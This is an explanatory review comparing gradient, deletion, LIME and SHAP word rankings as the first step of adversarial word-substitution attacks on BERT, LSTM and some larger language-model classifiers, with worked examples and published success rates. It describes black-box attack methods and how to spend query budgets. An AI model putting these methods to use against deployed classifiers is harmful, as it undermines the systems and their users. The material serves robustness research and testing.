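# Explainability attributions in place of gradients for ranking the words that sway a text classifier

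## How a word's influence on a classifier is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news items by topic. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks. Because a network works on numbers, its first layer replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that the network learned for that word during training. The later layers turn the embeddings into one probability per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, write the probability of class $k$ for a text $x$ as $f_k(x)$. When only one class is being discussed, this can be shortened to $f(x)$.

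Some words sway a classifier's output probability more than others. An attribution is a number that measures how much a word in a given input contributed to that output. Sorting the words by attribution produces a word ranking, which papers also call a word importance ranking or a saliency ranking.

These rankings are used partly to explain predictions and partly to test classifiers. A common test uses adversarial examples, which are texts with small edits that change the classifier's prediction but preserve the meaning. If changing "film" to "movie" in a hostile review flips the label to positive, the classifier has a fault. *Explain2Attack* (2020) describes the usual method for finding such texts. The tester picks the most important words, looks for synonyms that change the label, and keeps only candidates that stay close in meaning to the original sentence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019)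 introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack that follows this method, and tested it on classifiers of single texts and on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Many tests of a text classifier first rank the words in a text by influence, then replace them in that order. The ranking comes first because there are too many combinations of replacements to try them all. A fifty-word review with ten possible synonyms per word has $11^{50}$ versions, roughly $10^{52}$. A plain greedy search reconsiders every word before each edit, but with a ranking, the tester goes down the list once and stops when the label flips.

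### What the tester can see

The rankings a tester can compute depend on their access to the target model (the classifier under test). With weight access, the tester has the network's parameters and can run any calculation on them. With score access, the tester sends in text and gets back the class probabilities. With label-only access, the tester gets back only the predicted class. Security papers call weight access "white-box" and the other two "black-box", which hides a large difference between score access and label-only access.

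Testers often can't access a model's weights. Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that developers offer many current models only through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, similarly criticize earlier work for relying on gradients when the parameters are often unavailable in practice. An API usually charges for calls or limits them, so the tester also has a query budget, the number of times they may call the target model for one input.

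Some methods need no gradients but do need access to the model's embeddings. In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one that adds noise to the embeddings. They call it model-agnostic because it works on any network with an embedding layer, but a tester who can only send text to an API can't use it.

### Gradients

A gradient is a slope. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th word, with $m$ numbers in it. The derivative $\partial f/\partial e_i$ is also a list of $m$ numbers, and each states how fast the class probability would change if the matching number in the embedding moved a little. A ranking needs one number per word, and there are two common ways to get it:

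$$\text{norm: } \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input: } \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of search algorithms for text attacks, uses the norm of the gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) instead of the gradient of the probability. A norm is never negative, so a word that pushes the text towards the class gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it. Gradient times input keeps the sign. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, which means it uses the slope at the original input to estimate the effect of removing the word.

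Integrated gradients replaces that single slope with an average of many. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and add up the gradients along it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the individual input numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the attributions across its embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the all-zero embedding as the baseline. The attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property they call completeness.

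The gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients all require access to the model's weights. The first two need one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the length of the text. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. A tester who has the weights can run all three methods on their own machine without using up a hosted model's query budget.

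### Removing one word at a time

The simplest method without gradients is to take a word out and look at what happens:

$$D_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. This is the deletion ranking. A text of $n$ words costs $n+1$ calls, one for the original and one for each shortened text, and the tester needs the probabilities. With labels alone, $D_i$ is zero for every word whose removal doesn't flip the prediction, which in a long text may be every word.

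*Searching for a Search Method* lists two variants. One replaces the word with an "unknown word" token instead of deleting it. The other, PWWS, multiplies the effect of that token by the largest gain from any available replacement for the word. PWWS therefore brings part of the second step into the ranking, which requires a call to the classifier for every candidate replacement. Yang and colleagues object that the replacement token is one more setting to choose, and that a text with a token in the middle may not count as a near neighbour of the original once it has passed through the embedding layer.

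### LIME

Removing one word at a time does not show the effect of words that act together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which removes random sets of words and fits a small linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, examined LIME's public code for text and described what it does.

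Suppose that the text has $d$ distinct words. For each sample, LIME draws a number $s$ uniformly from 1 to $d$, then picks $s$ of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. A mask $z$, a row of $d$ ones and zeros, records which words stayed. The target model returns a probability for each shortened text. LIME then weights the sample by how much of the original is left:

$$\pi(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

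The kernel width $\nu$ has a default of 0.25. At that width a text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Last comes a weighted regression over all $N$ samples:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \beta^{\top} z_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are the attributions. The $\lambda$ term discourages large coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau note that it has little effect with the default 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words.

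LIME's samples are less local than its name suggests, because it picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so the average sample has lost about half its vocabulary. LIME also scores each distinct word, while gradients and deletion score each position, so a word that occurs four times gets one score from LIME and four from each of the other methods. Ribeiro and colleagues meant the output for human readers and capped the number of words in it, so a tester who wants to rank the whole text has to raise the cap. Yang and colleagues, whose LSTM classifiers (an older kind of network that processes text in sequence) took 80 words of input, set the cap to 80.

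Mardaoui and Garreau showed that, with a very wide kernel, LIME gives a word a large coefficient when the classifier's average output over samples containing that word is well above its average over samples containing other words. They also proved that LIME behaves sensibly on classifiers simple enough to check by hand. If the model only tests whether one particular word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. For a linear model over word frequencies, each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution, which leaves the ranking unchanged. However, these proofs cover only linear models and small decision trees, which can be interpreted without LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled way to choose the kernel width $\nu$, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

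LIME calls the classifier once per sample, which is 5,000 times by default, whereas deletion on a fifty-word review needs 51 calls. Testers often use fewer samples, and Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 model evaluations per explanation. LIME normally uses the classifier's scores, but Ribeiro and colleagues allow $f$ to be a yes-or-no indicator instead of a probability, so the method can also run on labels alone.

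### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the payoff is the change in the class probability. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the probability moves when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average of that movement over all $n!$ orders. An equivalent formula sums over every set $S$ of the other words:

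$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several ways of estimating Shapley values together under the name SHAP. They argue for Shapley values by considering all methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, including LIME, and showing that only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output; an absent feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's number does not fall.

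The exact sum needs the output for every subset of words, and twenty words already have 1,048,576 subsets. So people sample. Draw $M$ random orders, add the words in each order, and average:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\Big[f(B_t\cup\{i\}) - f(B_t)\Big]$$

where $B_t$ holds the words that came before word $i$ in order $t$. One order costs about $n$ calls, so twenty orders of a fifty-word review cost about 1,000. Sampling of this kind needs score access and nothing more.

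Kernel SHAP reaches the same values by LIME's route, a weighted regression on masks, with a different kernel. A mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

LIME's kernel gives the most weight to texts that have lost few words, while Kernel SHAP's gives the most to texts that are either nearly complete or nearly empty. For a ten-word text, a mask that drops one word or keeps only one gets seventy times the weight of a mask that drops five. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's kernel is a rule of thumb and doesn't recover the Shapley values. They also report that Kernel SHAP's regression needs fewer calls to the classifier than sampling orderings of the words does for similar accuracy.

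It is not obvious what a text with "missing" words should be. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the words in $S$, averaged over what might have stood in the other places. In practice people approximate that average, for instance by filling in words from other texts, or they delete or mask the missing words. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such hybrid inputs may look unlike anything the network met in training and distort the attributions. Some SHAP methods also need the network's weights. One of these is Deep SHAP, which passes its scores backwards through the layers of the network and which Yang and colleagues ran under the name "SHAP". Readers therefore need to know which SHAP method produced a result before they can judge whether it applies to a closed model.

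### Three words, worked through

A made-up classifier starts with a probability of 0.50 that a review is negative. It adds 0.40 if the review contains "dull", "boring" or both, and 0.05 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words therefore gets a probability of 0.95.

Deletion ranks the words incorrectly here. Removing "dull" leaves "boring" in place, so the probability stays at 0.95 and "dull" scores 0. "Boring" also scores 0, because "dull" remains when it is removed. Removing "slow" lowers the probability to 0.90, so "slow" scores 0.05 and ranks first.

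A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the classifier's score over all the orders in which the words can be added. "Dull" adds 0.40 in the half of the orders where it comes before "boring" and nothing in the rest, so its value is 0.20. The value of "boring" is also 0.20, for the same reason. "Slow" adds 0.05 in every order, so its value is 0.05. The three values sum to 0.45, which is the difference between the starting score of 0.50 and the final score of 0.95.

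An unweighted linear fit gives the same numbers. Three words have eight masks, and in a balanced set like this, each word's coefficient is the mean output with the word minus the mean output without it. The output includes the 0.40 in every mask with "dull" and in half of the masks without it, because those contain "boring", so the difference is again 0.20.

That match is partly luck. With three interchangeable words instead of two, each would get a Shapley value of about 0.13 but a linear coefficient of 0.10. Even with two, the fitted line has an intercept of 0.60 and predicts 1.05 for the full review, which is not a valid probability. Lundberg and Lee's adding-up property rules out this kind of failure. LIME itself does not weight the masks equally. With its default sampling and kernel, and enough samples to make noise negligible, the coefficients for this classifier are about 0.17, 0.17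 and 0.12. The ranking is unchanged, but "slow" looks more than twice as important as it is. This happens because a linear model cannot represent an "or" exactly, and the weights affect how the resulting error is distributed among the coefficients.

To compute gradients for this example, we can treat each word's presence as a number from 0 to 1 and make the 0.40 depend on the sum of the values for "dull" and "boring", capped at 1. In the full review that sum is 2, so changing either word's presence slightly does not affect the score. Both gradients are therefore zero, and "slow" ranks first, as it does with deletion.

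Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use nearly this network, with two inputs that are both switched on. Setting either input to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. They add that gradient times input has the same fault, because it multiplies the input by that zero gradient. This is called saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of the model's output around the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also warns that an important feature can get an attribution of zero, and calls this a well-known problem.

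Integrated gradients avoids this problem, at least in this example. The sum of "dull" and "boring" stays under the cap for the first half of the path from an empty review to the full one, so each word is credited with half of 0.40, or 0.20.

| Ranking | "dull" | "boring" | "slow" | Access | Cost for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | weights | one forward and one backward run |
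| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | weights | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | scores | $n+1$ calls |
| Linear fit, all masks equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | scores | $2^n$ calls |
| LIME, default settings | about 0.17 | about 0.17 | about 0.12 | scores | 5,000 calls |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | scores | about $n$ calls per order |

A flat output does not always spoil a gradient ranking. When a two-class network assigns 99.9% probability to one class, the final step that converts its score into a probability makes every gradient tiny, but it shrinks them all by the same factor, so the order of the words doesn't change. Flattening earlier in the network distorts the ranking because it shrinks the gradients for some words much more than for others. Redundancy causes this kind of flattening, and it is common in reviews because people who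 hate a film tend to say so more than once.

For an attack, the difference can be large. Suppose the tester may neutralise two words. If they follow the deletion ranking, they neutralise "slow" and then "dull", and the probability of "negative" is still 0.90. If they follow the Shapley values, they neutralise "dull" and "boring", and the probability falls to 0.55. However, the first of those two edits has no visible effect on its own, so an attack that keeps only edits with an immediate effect would discard it and lose the benefit of the better ranking.

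### Three different quantities

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, usually one that doesn't lead to any actual word. Deletion measures the effect of removing one word and keeping the rest. LIME and SHAP average over many removals, most of them with other words gone too. In their work on image classifiers, Vora and Samala lack the model's weights and cannot compute the gradient, so they use LIME weights instead. That substitution fails in the three-word example, because the gradient of "dull" is 0 and its LIME weight is not.

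Yang and colleagues show formally that LIME, Kernel SHAP and deletion all fit a linear function to changes in the output, and differ only in which altered texts they use and how they weight them. As the alterations shrink towards zero, the fit becomes the gradient. None of the methods is therefore just a worse approximation of another. It is hard to determine from theory alone which one suits an attack, because an attack replaces a word with a near-synonym, which is a bigger change than a gradient assumes and usually a smaller one than removing the word.

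Averaging methods can also give different results from each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, starting from zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

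### How researchers score a ranking

Most experiments judge a ranking by how well an attack works when it uses that ranking. The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which an altered text changes the prediction. Accuracy after attack is the share of texts the classifier still gets right. If a classifier gets 90% of texts right and an attack changes the prediction for four in five of those, its accuracy after attack is 18%. Both figures depend on the replacement step as much as on the ranking, so a fair comparison of rankings keeps that step fixed. It should also count calls to the target model, because an attack that makes 5,000 calls for LIME before its first edit uses up calls that an attack with a deletion ranking could have used to try replacements.

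Other experiments, which don't involve attacks, measure a ranking's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the classifier relies on, regardless of what people find plausible. The usual test is to mask the top-ranked words and measure how much accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues call their version delta accuracy. They take texts that the classifier labels correctly, mask the top 1, 5, 10 or 15 words, and report the share it then gets wrong, with a random ranking as the baseline.

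Stability is how little a ranking changes when someone reruns the method or edits the text slightly, and it calls for a way to compare two lists. Kendall's tau takes every pair of words and subtracts the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order from the share that they put in the same order, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. Top-K overlap is the share of the first $K$ words that both lists contain; Tang and colleagues use $K = 5$. Burger and colleagues prefer rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives the top places the most weight:

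$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1}\,A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the overlap of the two top-$k$ lists as a share of $k$, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight given to lower places falls. The measure must count a fall from 1st to 10th place more heavily than a fall from 10th to 20th. It must also handle lists of different words, because once a tester replaces a word, the new ranking contains a word that the old one lacks, and Kendall's tau cannot compare such lists.

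The masking test has a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described for images and that also applies to text. If the score falls when a tester blanks out part of an input, the missing part may have been important, or the network may never have been trained on inputs with gaps. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the model or the effect of an unusual input, so they argued from axioms instead.

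## Gradient rankings against rankings from removing words

Theory doesn't settle whether a tester loses anything by ranking words without gradients. *Searching for a Search Method* reports the most direct experiment, which attacked the same texts with the same replacement step and changed only the order in which the attack visited the words. The classifier types it tested date from 2018 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current models.

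### One attack, five orders

The attack tries every allowed replacement for each word on the ranked list and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It changes each word at most once and skips stop words such as "the".

The researchers ran this attack with five orders: the unknown-token ranking, the deletion ranking, PWWS, the norm of the loss gradient, and a random shuffle. They attacked an LSTM and BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018 and developers fine-tune for specific tasks. The texts were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews from the MR dataset, and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

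They also varied the source of the replacements. They used GloVe word embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, the HowNet dictionary, which describes words by basic units of meaning, and WordNet, a database of English synonyms. A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original text.

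Because of that last rule, the order can matter even in an attack that may visit every word. Each edit uses up some of the permitted difference from the original, so an early edit that achieves nothing can prevent a useful one later.

The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Classifier, texts, replacements | Unknown token | Deletion | PWWS | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp, GloVe | 33.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
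| BERT, Yelp, HowNet | 92.3 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
| BERT, Yelp, WordNet | 55.3 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| BERT, MR, GloVe | 17.8 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| BERT, MR, HowNet | 53.6 | 53.6 | 73.6 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| BERT, MR, WordNet | 55.6 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| BERT, SNLI, GloVe | 19.3 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| BERT, SNLI, HowNet | 85.1 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 82.6 |
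| BERT, SNLI, WordNet | 47.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| LSTM, Yelp, GloVe | 49.3 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| LSTM, Yelp, HowNet | 95.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| LSTM, Yelp, WordNet | 75.8 | 75.3 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| LSTM, MR, GloVe | 35.8 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 34.4 |
| LSTM, MR, HowNet | 81.0 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 76.6 | 68.0 |
| LSTM, MR, WordNet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 71.8 |

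The choice of ranking makes a large difference for BERT on Yelp with HowNet replacements. The unknown-token ranking flipped 92.3% of the labels with an average of 344 calls to the classifier, deletion flipped 91.9% with 364, and PWWS flipped 95.1% with 1,300. The gradient ranking, which needs the classifier's weights, flipped 77.6% with 189 calls, and random order flipped 72.3% with 279. The gradient ranking's improvement over random order was only about a quarter of the unknown-token ranking's improvement.

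With WordNet replacements on the same reviews, the ranking makes little difference. The unknown token reaches 55.3%, the gradient 53.7% and random order 53.9%. The gradient does better than the unknown token in a few cases, such as MR with HowNet, where it leads by 56.6% to 53.6%, but that is a difference of 15 texts out of 500.

Oddly, for BERT on SNLI with HowNet, the gradient ranking flipped fewer labels (68.4%) than a random shuffle (82.6%). The gap of 142 texts is too large to be noise, and *Searching for a Search Method* does not explain it. One possible reason is that the gradient norm ignores direction, so the attack may have used its permitted changes on words whose replacements barely lowered the probability. This is a guess, and there are no LSTM results on SNLI to check it against.

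The unknown-token ranking beats random order in all 15 rows, by an average of 9.4 percentage points with HowNet and 1.4 with the other two sources. The gradient ranking beats random order by an average of 1.4 points across all rows. The researchers write that the unknown-token and deletion rankings match or beat the gradient in 12 of 15 cases. Their figures support this for the unknown token. Deletion matches or beats the gradient in nine cases, though four of its six losses are smaller than one point.

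The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) summarises these results as showing that the gradient performs similarly with less computation. That summary is fair for GloVe and WordNet but not for HowNet. The survey also says the gradient norm might rank words poorly because it leaves out the gradient's direction, without which a tester can't predict precisely what a replacement will do.

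### What the calls pay for

On Yelp with GloVe, the attack on BERT used 55 calls per success when it ranked words by gradient and 187 when it ranked them by replacing each with the unknown token. Most of the difference comes from the one call per word that the unknown-token ranking makes before the first edit. The gradient and random orders therefore did best when the researchers capped the number of calls very tightly. Under all but the tightest caps, the unknown-token and deletion rankings beat random order.

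The call counts cover successful attacks only. If an order fails on the difficult texts, its average excludes them and understates how many calls it needs. So the averages of 189 calls for the gradient on Yelp with HowNet and 344 for the unknown token cover different sets of reviews.

On short texts with few permitted replacements, ranking the words can waste calls. For BERT on SNLI with GloVe, the unknown-token attack used 22 calls per success and flipped 19.3% of the labels. Plain greedy search, which skips the ranking, used 7 calls and flipped 19.8%.

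### PWWS measures how replaceable a word is

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS. Let $S_i$ be the fall in the probability of the correct class when an unknown token replaces word $i$, which they call the word's saliency, and $\Delta_i$ the largest fall that any synonym causes. The score that determines the order is

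$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\;\Delta_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. It also reduces the relative differences between them. A word with a saliency of 0.40 gets only 1.4 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.05, while $\Delta_i$ enters the formula unchanged.

Suppose "dull" has a saliency of 0.40 and "plot" has 0.05, but the best synonym for "dull" lowers the probability by only 0.05, while the best one for "plot" lowers it by 0.20. The unknown-token ranking puts "dull" first, but PWWS scores "plot" nearly three times as high as "dull". PWWS therefore mostly measures how much the attack can gain by replacing a word, and to a much lesser extent how far the classifier relies on it. It needs many calls to the classifier but no gradients.

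Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on two older types of classifier, LSTMs and convolutional networks. They compared it with two attacks that use the same method to pick synonyms, one replacing words in reading order and the other in order of saliency. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, their convolutional network was 86.6% accurate before any attack. The reading-order attack reduced its accuracy to 10.0% and replaced 15.1% of the words. The saliency-order attack reduced it to 9.6% and replaced 14.4%, while PWWS reduced it to 5.5% and replaced 3.8%.

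Saliency order did better than reading order in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, worse in two and the same in one. Ranking words by their influence on the classifier therefore had almost no advantage over taking them from left to right, and the improvement came from the information about replacements. The comparison also includes a gradient attack, which did much worse, but it uses the gradient to choose the synonyms as well, so it doesn't test the ranking alone.

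In the table above, PWWS beats the unknown token in every row, by the widest margin for BERT on MR with HowNet (73.6% against 53.6%). But *Searching for a Search Method* questions whether PWWS is worth using. Plain greedy search needed fewer calls than PWWS in 8 of the 15 cases, and its success rate was about 1.5 points higher on average.

### When random order is good enough

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) repeated most of these attacks on BERT with MR and SNLI, but not the gradient ranking. It also found that the average word in the GloVe vocabulary has 0.72 neighbours similar enough for the GloVe rule to allow as replacements, and the other rules exclude some of those. If most words have no permitted replacement, the order in which an attack tries them can't matter much. On MR, random order flipped 16.8% of the labels and the unknown-token ranking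 flipped 17.8%. On SNLI, the figures were 18.3% and 19.6%.

Berger and colleagues then dropped all the similarity and part-of-speech rules and allowed each word to be replaced by any of its 50 nearest neighbours. Random order and the unknown-token ranking both flipped 99.6% of the MR labels and all of the SNLI labels. But on MR, random order replaced 20.2% of the words, compared with 16.6% for the unknown-token ranking and 10.0% for PWWS.

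A success rate can therefore fail to show the value of a ranking when the rules allow either almost no edits or so many that any order works. HowNet falls between these extremes because it offers many replacements but the edited text must stay close to the original.

Berger and colleagues also test a cruder baseline, "Random", which shuffles the words and picks each replacement at random, with one try per word. It flipped 11.5% of the MR labels under the strict rules and 68.3% without them, though without them it replaced half the words. With repeated passes through the text, it reached 17.3% under the similarity rules with about 15 calls, half as many as the unknown-token attack needed for 17.8%. They concluded that the rules were too strict, and the classifiers too easy to fool, for the benchmark to separate good search methods from poor ones. The near-perfect rates without rules are not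 much better evidence, because nothing ensures that the altered texts keep their meaning.

Rankings matter much more when the tester limits the number of edits. *Is BERT Really Robust?* compared the deletion ranking with a random choice of words, changing the same share of words in both cases. BERT's accuracy after attack on MR was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% with random choice. The figures were 12.5% and 80.8% on a set of news articles, and 4.0% and 59.2% on SNLI. The comparison favors the ranking because the share was set to what the ranked attack had needed.

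Two other experiments found smaller effects in the same direction. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) used MNLI, another set of sentence pairs. Accuracy after the attack was 7.9% when the most important words were replaced first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% when the least important words were replaced first. The attack changed 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of words, respectively. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) ranks words by combining attention scores from a separate model with the effect of a few sampled replacements. On IMDB, using random order instead lowered the attack's success rate against BERT from 96.4% to 90.5% and raised the share of changed words from 7.5% to 13.3%. In these experiments, the main benefit of ranking was that the attack changed fewer words.

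### The gradient as a cheap ordering

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) chose the gradient ranking for its speed. Their method, A2T, is a form of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered texts so that it learns to resist them. A2T attacks about a fifth of the training set before each adversarial pass through the data, so a slow attack would hold up training. The developer also has the model's weights and can always compute a gradient.

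A2T scores each word by the sum of the absolute values in its loss gradient. Yoo and Qi timed attacks on BERT using 1,000 IMDB reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds with its usual deletion ranking and 8,760 seconds with the gradient ranking. Full A2T took 5,988 seconds, partly because it also uses a smaller model to check similarity.

Yoo and Qi give no success rates with their timings. Instead, they cite the earlier comparison, in which the gradient indeed matched deletion for GloVe neighbours, the kind of replacement A2T uses. They also propose a variant, A2T-MLM, which takes replacements from BERT's guesses at a missing word, a kind the earlier comparison did not cover.

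For a tester without the weights, a LIME or SHAP ranking should have to beat the unknown-token ranking at the same number of calls, with random order as the minimum, but it need not match the gradient ranking. The gradient takes little compute, but on Yelp with HowNet, a method that reproduced its ranking perfectly would have done about 15 points worse than swapping in an unknown token. These experiments tested only the size of the gradient, however, and integrated gradients might do better.

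### Later models

No one appears to have repeated the five-way comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025), which fine-tuned three Polish BERT-type models. It altered the one to ten top-ranked words of each text using typos, spelling mistakes and related words. SHAP did best. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did about as well as choosing words at random.

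Integrated gradients did much better than the plain gradient in some of these tests. On shop reviews with the Polish RoBERTa model, the success rate was 21% with integrated gradients and 10% with the plain gradient, so the plain gradient's poor result there comes from its formula and not from gradients in general. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not include a ranking from deleting words. They also attacked larger generative models, but with rankings computed on the small ones.

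The gradient does better at finding words an attacker has already altered. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, found that the gradient norm identifies these words much better than random selection does.

There is even less evidence for large language models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that asks the model how confident it is in its answer, removes words one at a time and ranks them by how much the stated confidence changes. It reports that this ranking can make the attack more effective, but it excludes rankings that need access to the model's internals, so it does not compare this ranking with gradient rankings.

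Researchers still use the gradient ranking on BERT-type classifiers. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a BERT-based detector of web attacks and reports that the detector holds up reasonably well against four attacks that don't need the detector's weights, but less well against A2T-MLM. It suggests A2T-MLM's gradient ranking as a possible reason. The five attacks also differ in how they choose replacements and check similarity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

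## LIME and SHAP when the classifier returns probabilities

When a tester can see the classifier's probabilities, the baseline for LIME and SHAP is to rank words by deleting or masking them one at a time. This usually did about as well as using the gradient, or better. LIME and SHAP need the same access but make more calls to the classifier.

It's unclear whether the extra calls lead to a better attack. LIME did better than masking on one set of long film reviews and about the same on a set of short ones. On misinformation classifiers, it did worse than masking slightly more often than it did better. The SHAP experiments don't isolate the effect of the ranking. Most of the classifiers are LSTMs or BERT-type models from 2018 and 2019, though one SHAP experiment includes GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

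### LIME in place of masking

In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) started from BERT-ATTACK, which ranks words by masking them one at a time. They objected that this "ignores the correlations between words", so they ranked the words with LIME instead.

Their attack takes the top words from LIME's list and uses BERT to generate candidate replacements for each one. It tries the candidates and keeps the one that most lowers the score of the correct class. It stops when the label flips or when it has changed a quarter of the words.

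They attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. "Fake" contains long news articles that are either real or fake, and AG News contains short news items sorted by topic. Accuracy and the share of words changed are in per cent:

| | IMDB | Yelp | Fake | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 215 | 157 | 885 | 43 |
| Accuracy before attack | 90.9 | 95.6 | 97.8 | 94.2 |
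| Accuracy after BERT-ATTACK | 11.4 | 5.1 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy after LIME attack | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| Words changed, BERT-ATTACK | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 15.4 |
| Words changed, LIME attack | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 18.3 |
| Calls, BERT-ATTACK | 454 | 273 | 1,558 | 213 |
| Calls, LIME attack | 742 | 352 | 2,981 | 387 |

LIME did better on the two datasets with the longest texts and worse on the other two. The Yelp difference is ten texts in 1,000, which could be chance. The other three differences, between 56 and 95 texts, are too large to be chance alone.

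The result on Fake is weaker than it looks because the LIME attack changed about 35 words per article, while BERT-ATTACK changed about 10. An attack that changes more than three times as many words will usually flip more labels, regardless of the order in which it changes them. The LIME attack's output was also less similar to the original text, scoring 0.65 on an automatic measure compared with 0.81 for BERT-ATTACK.

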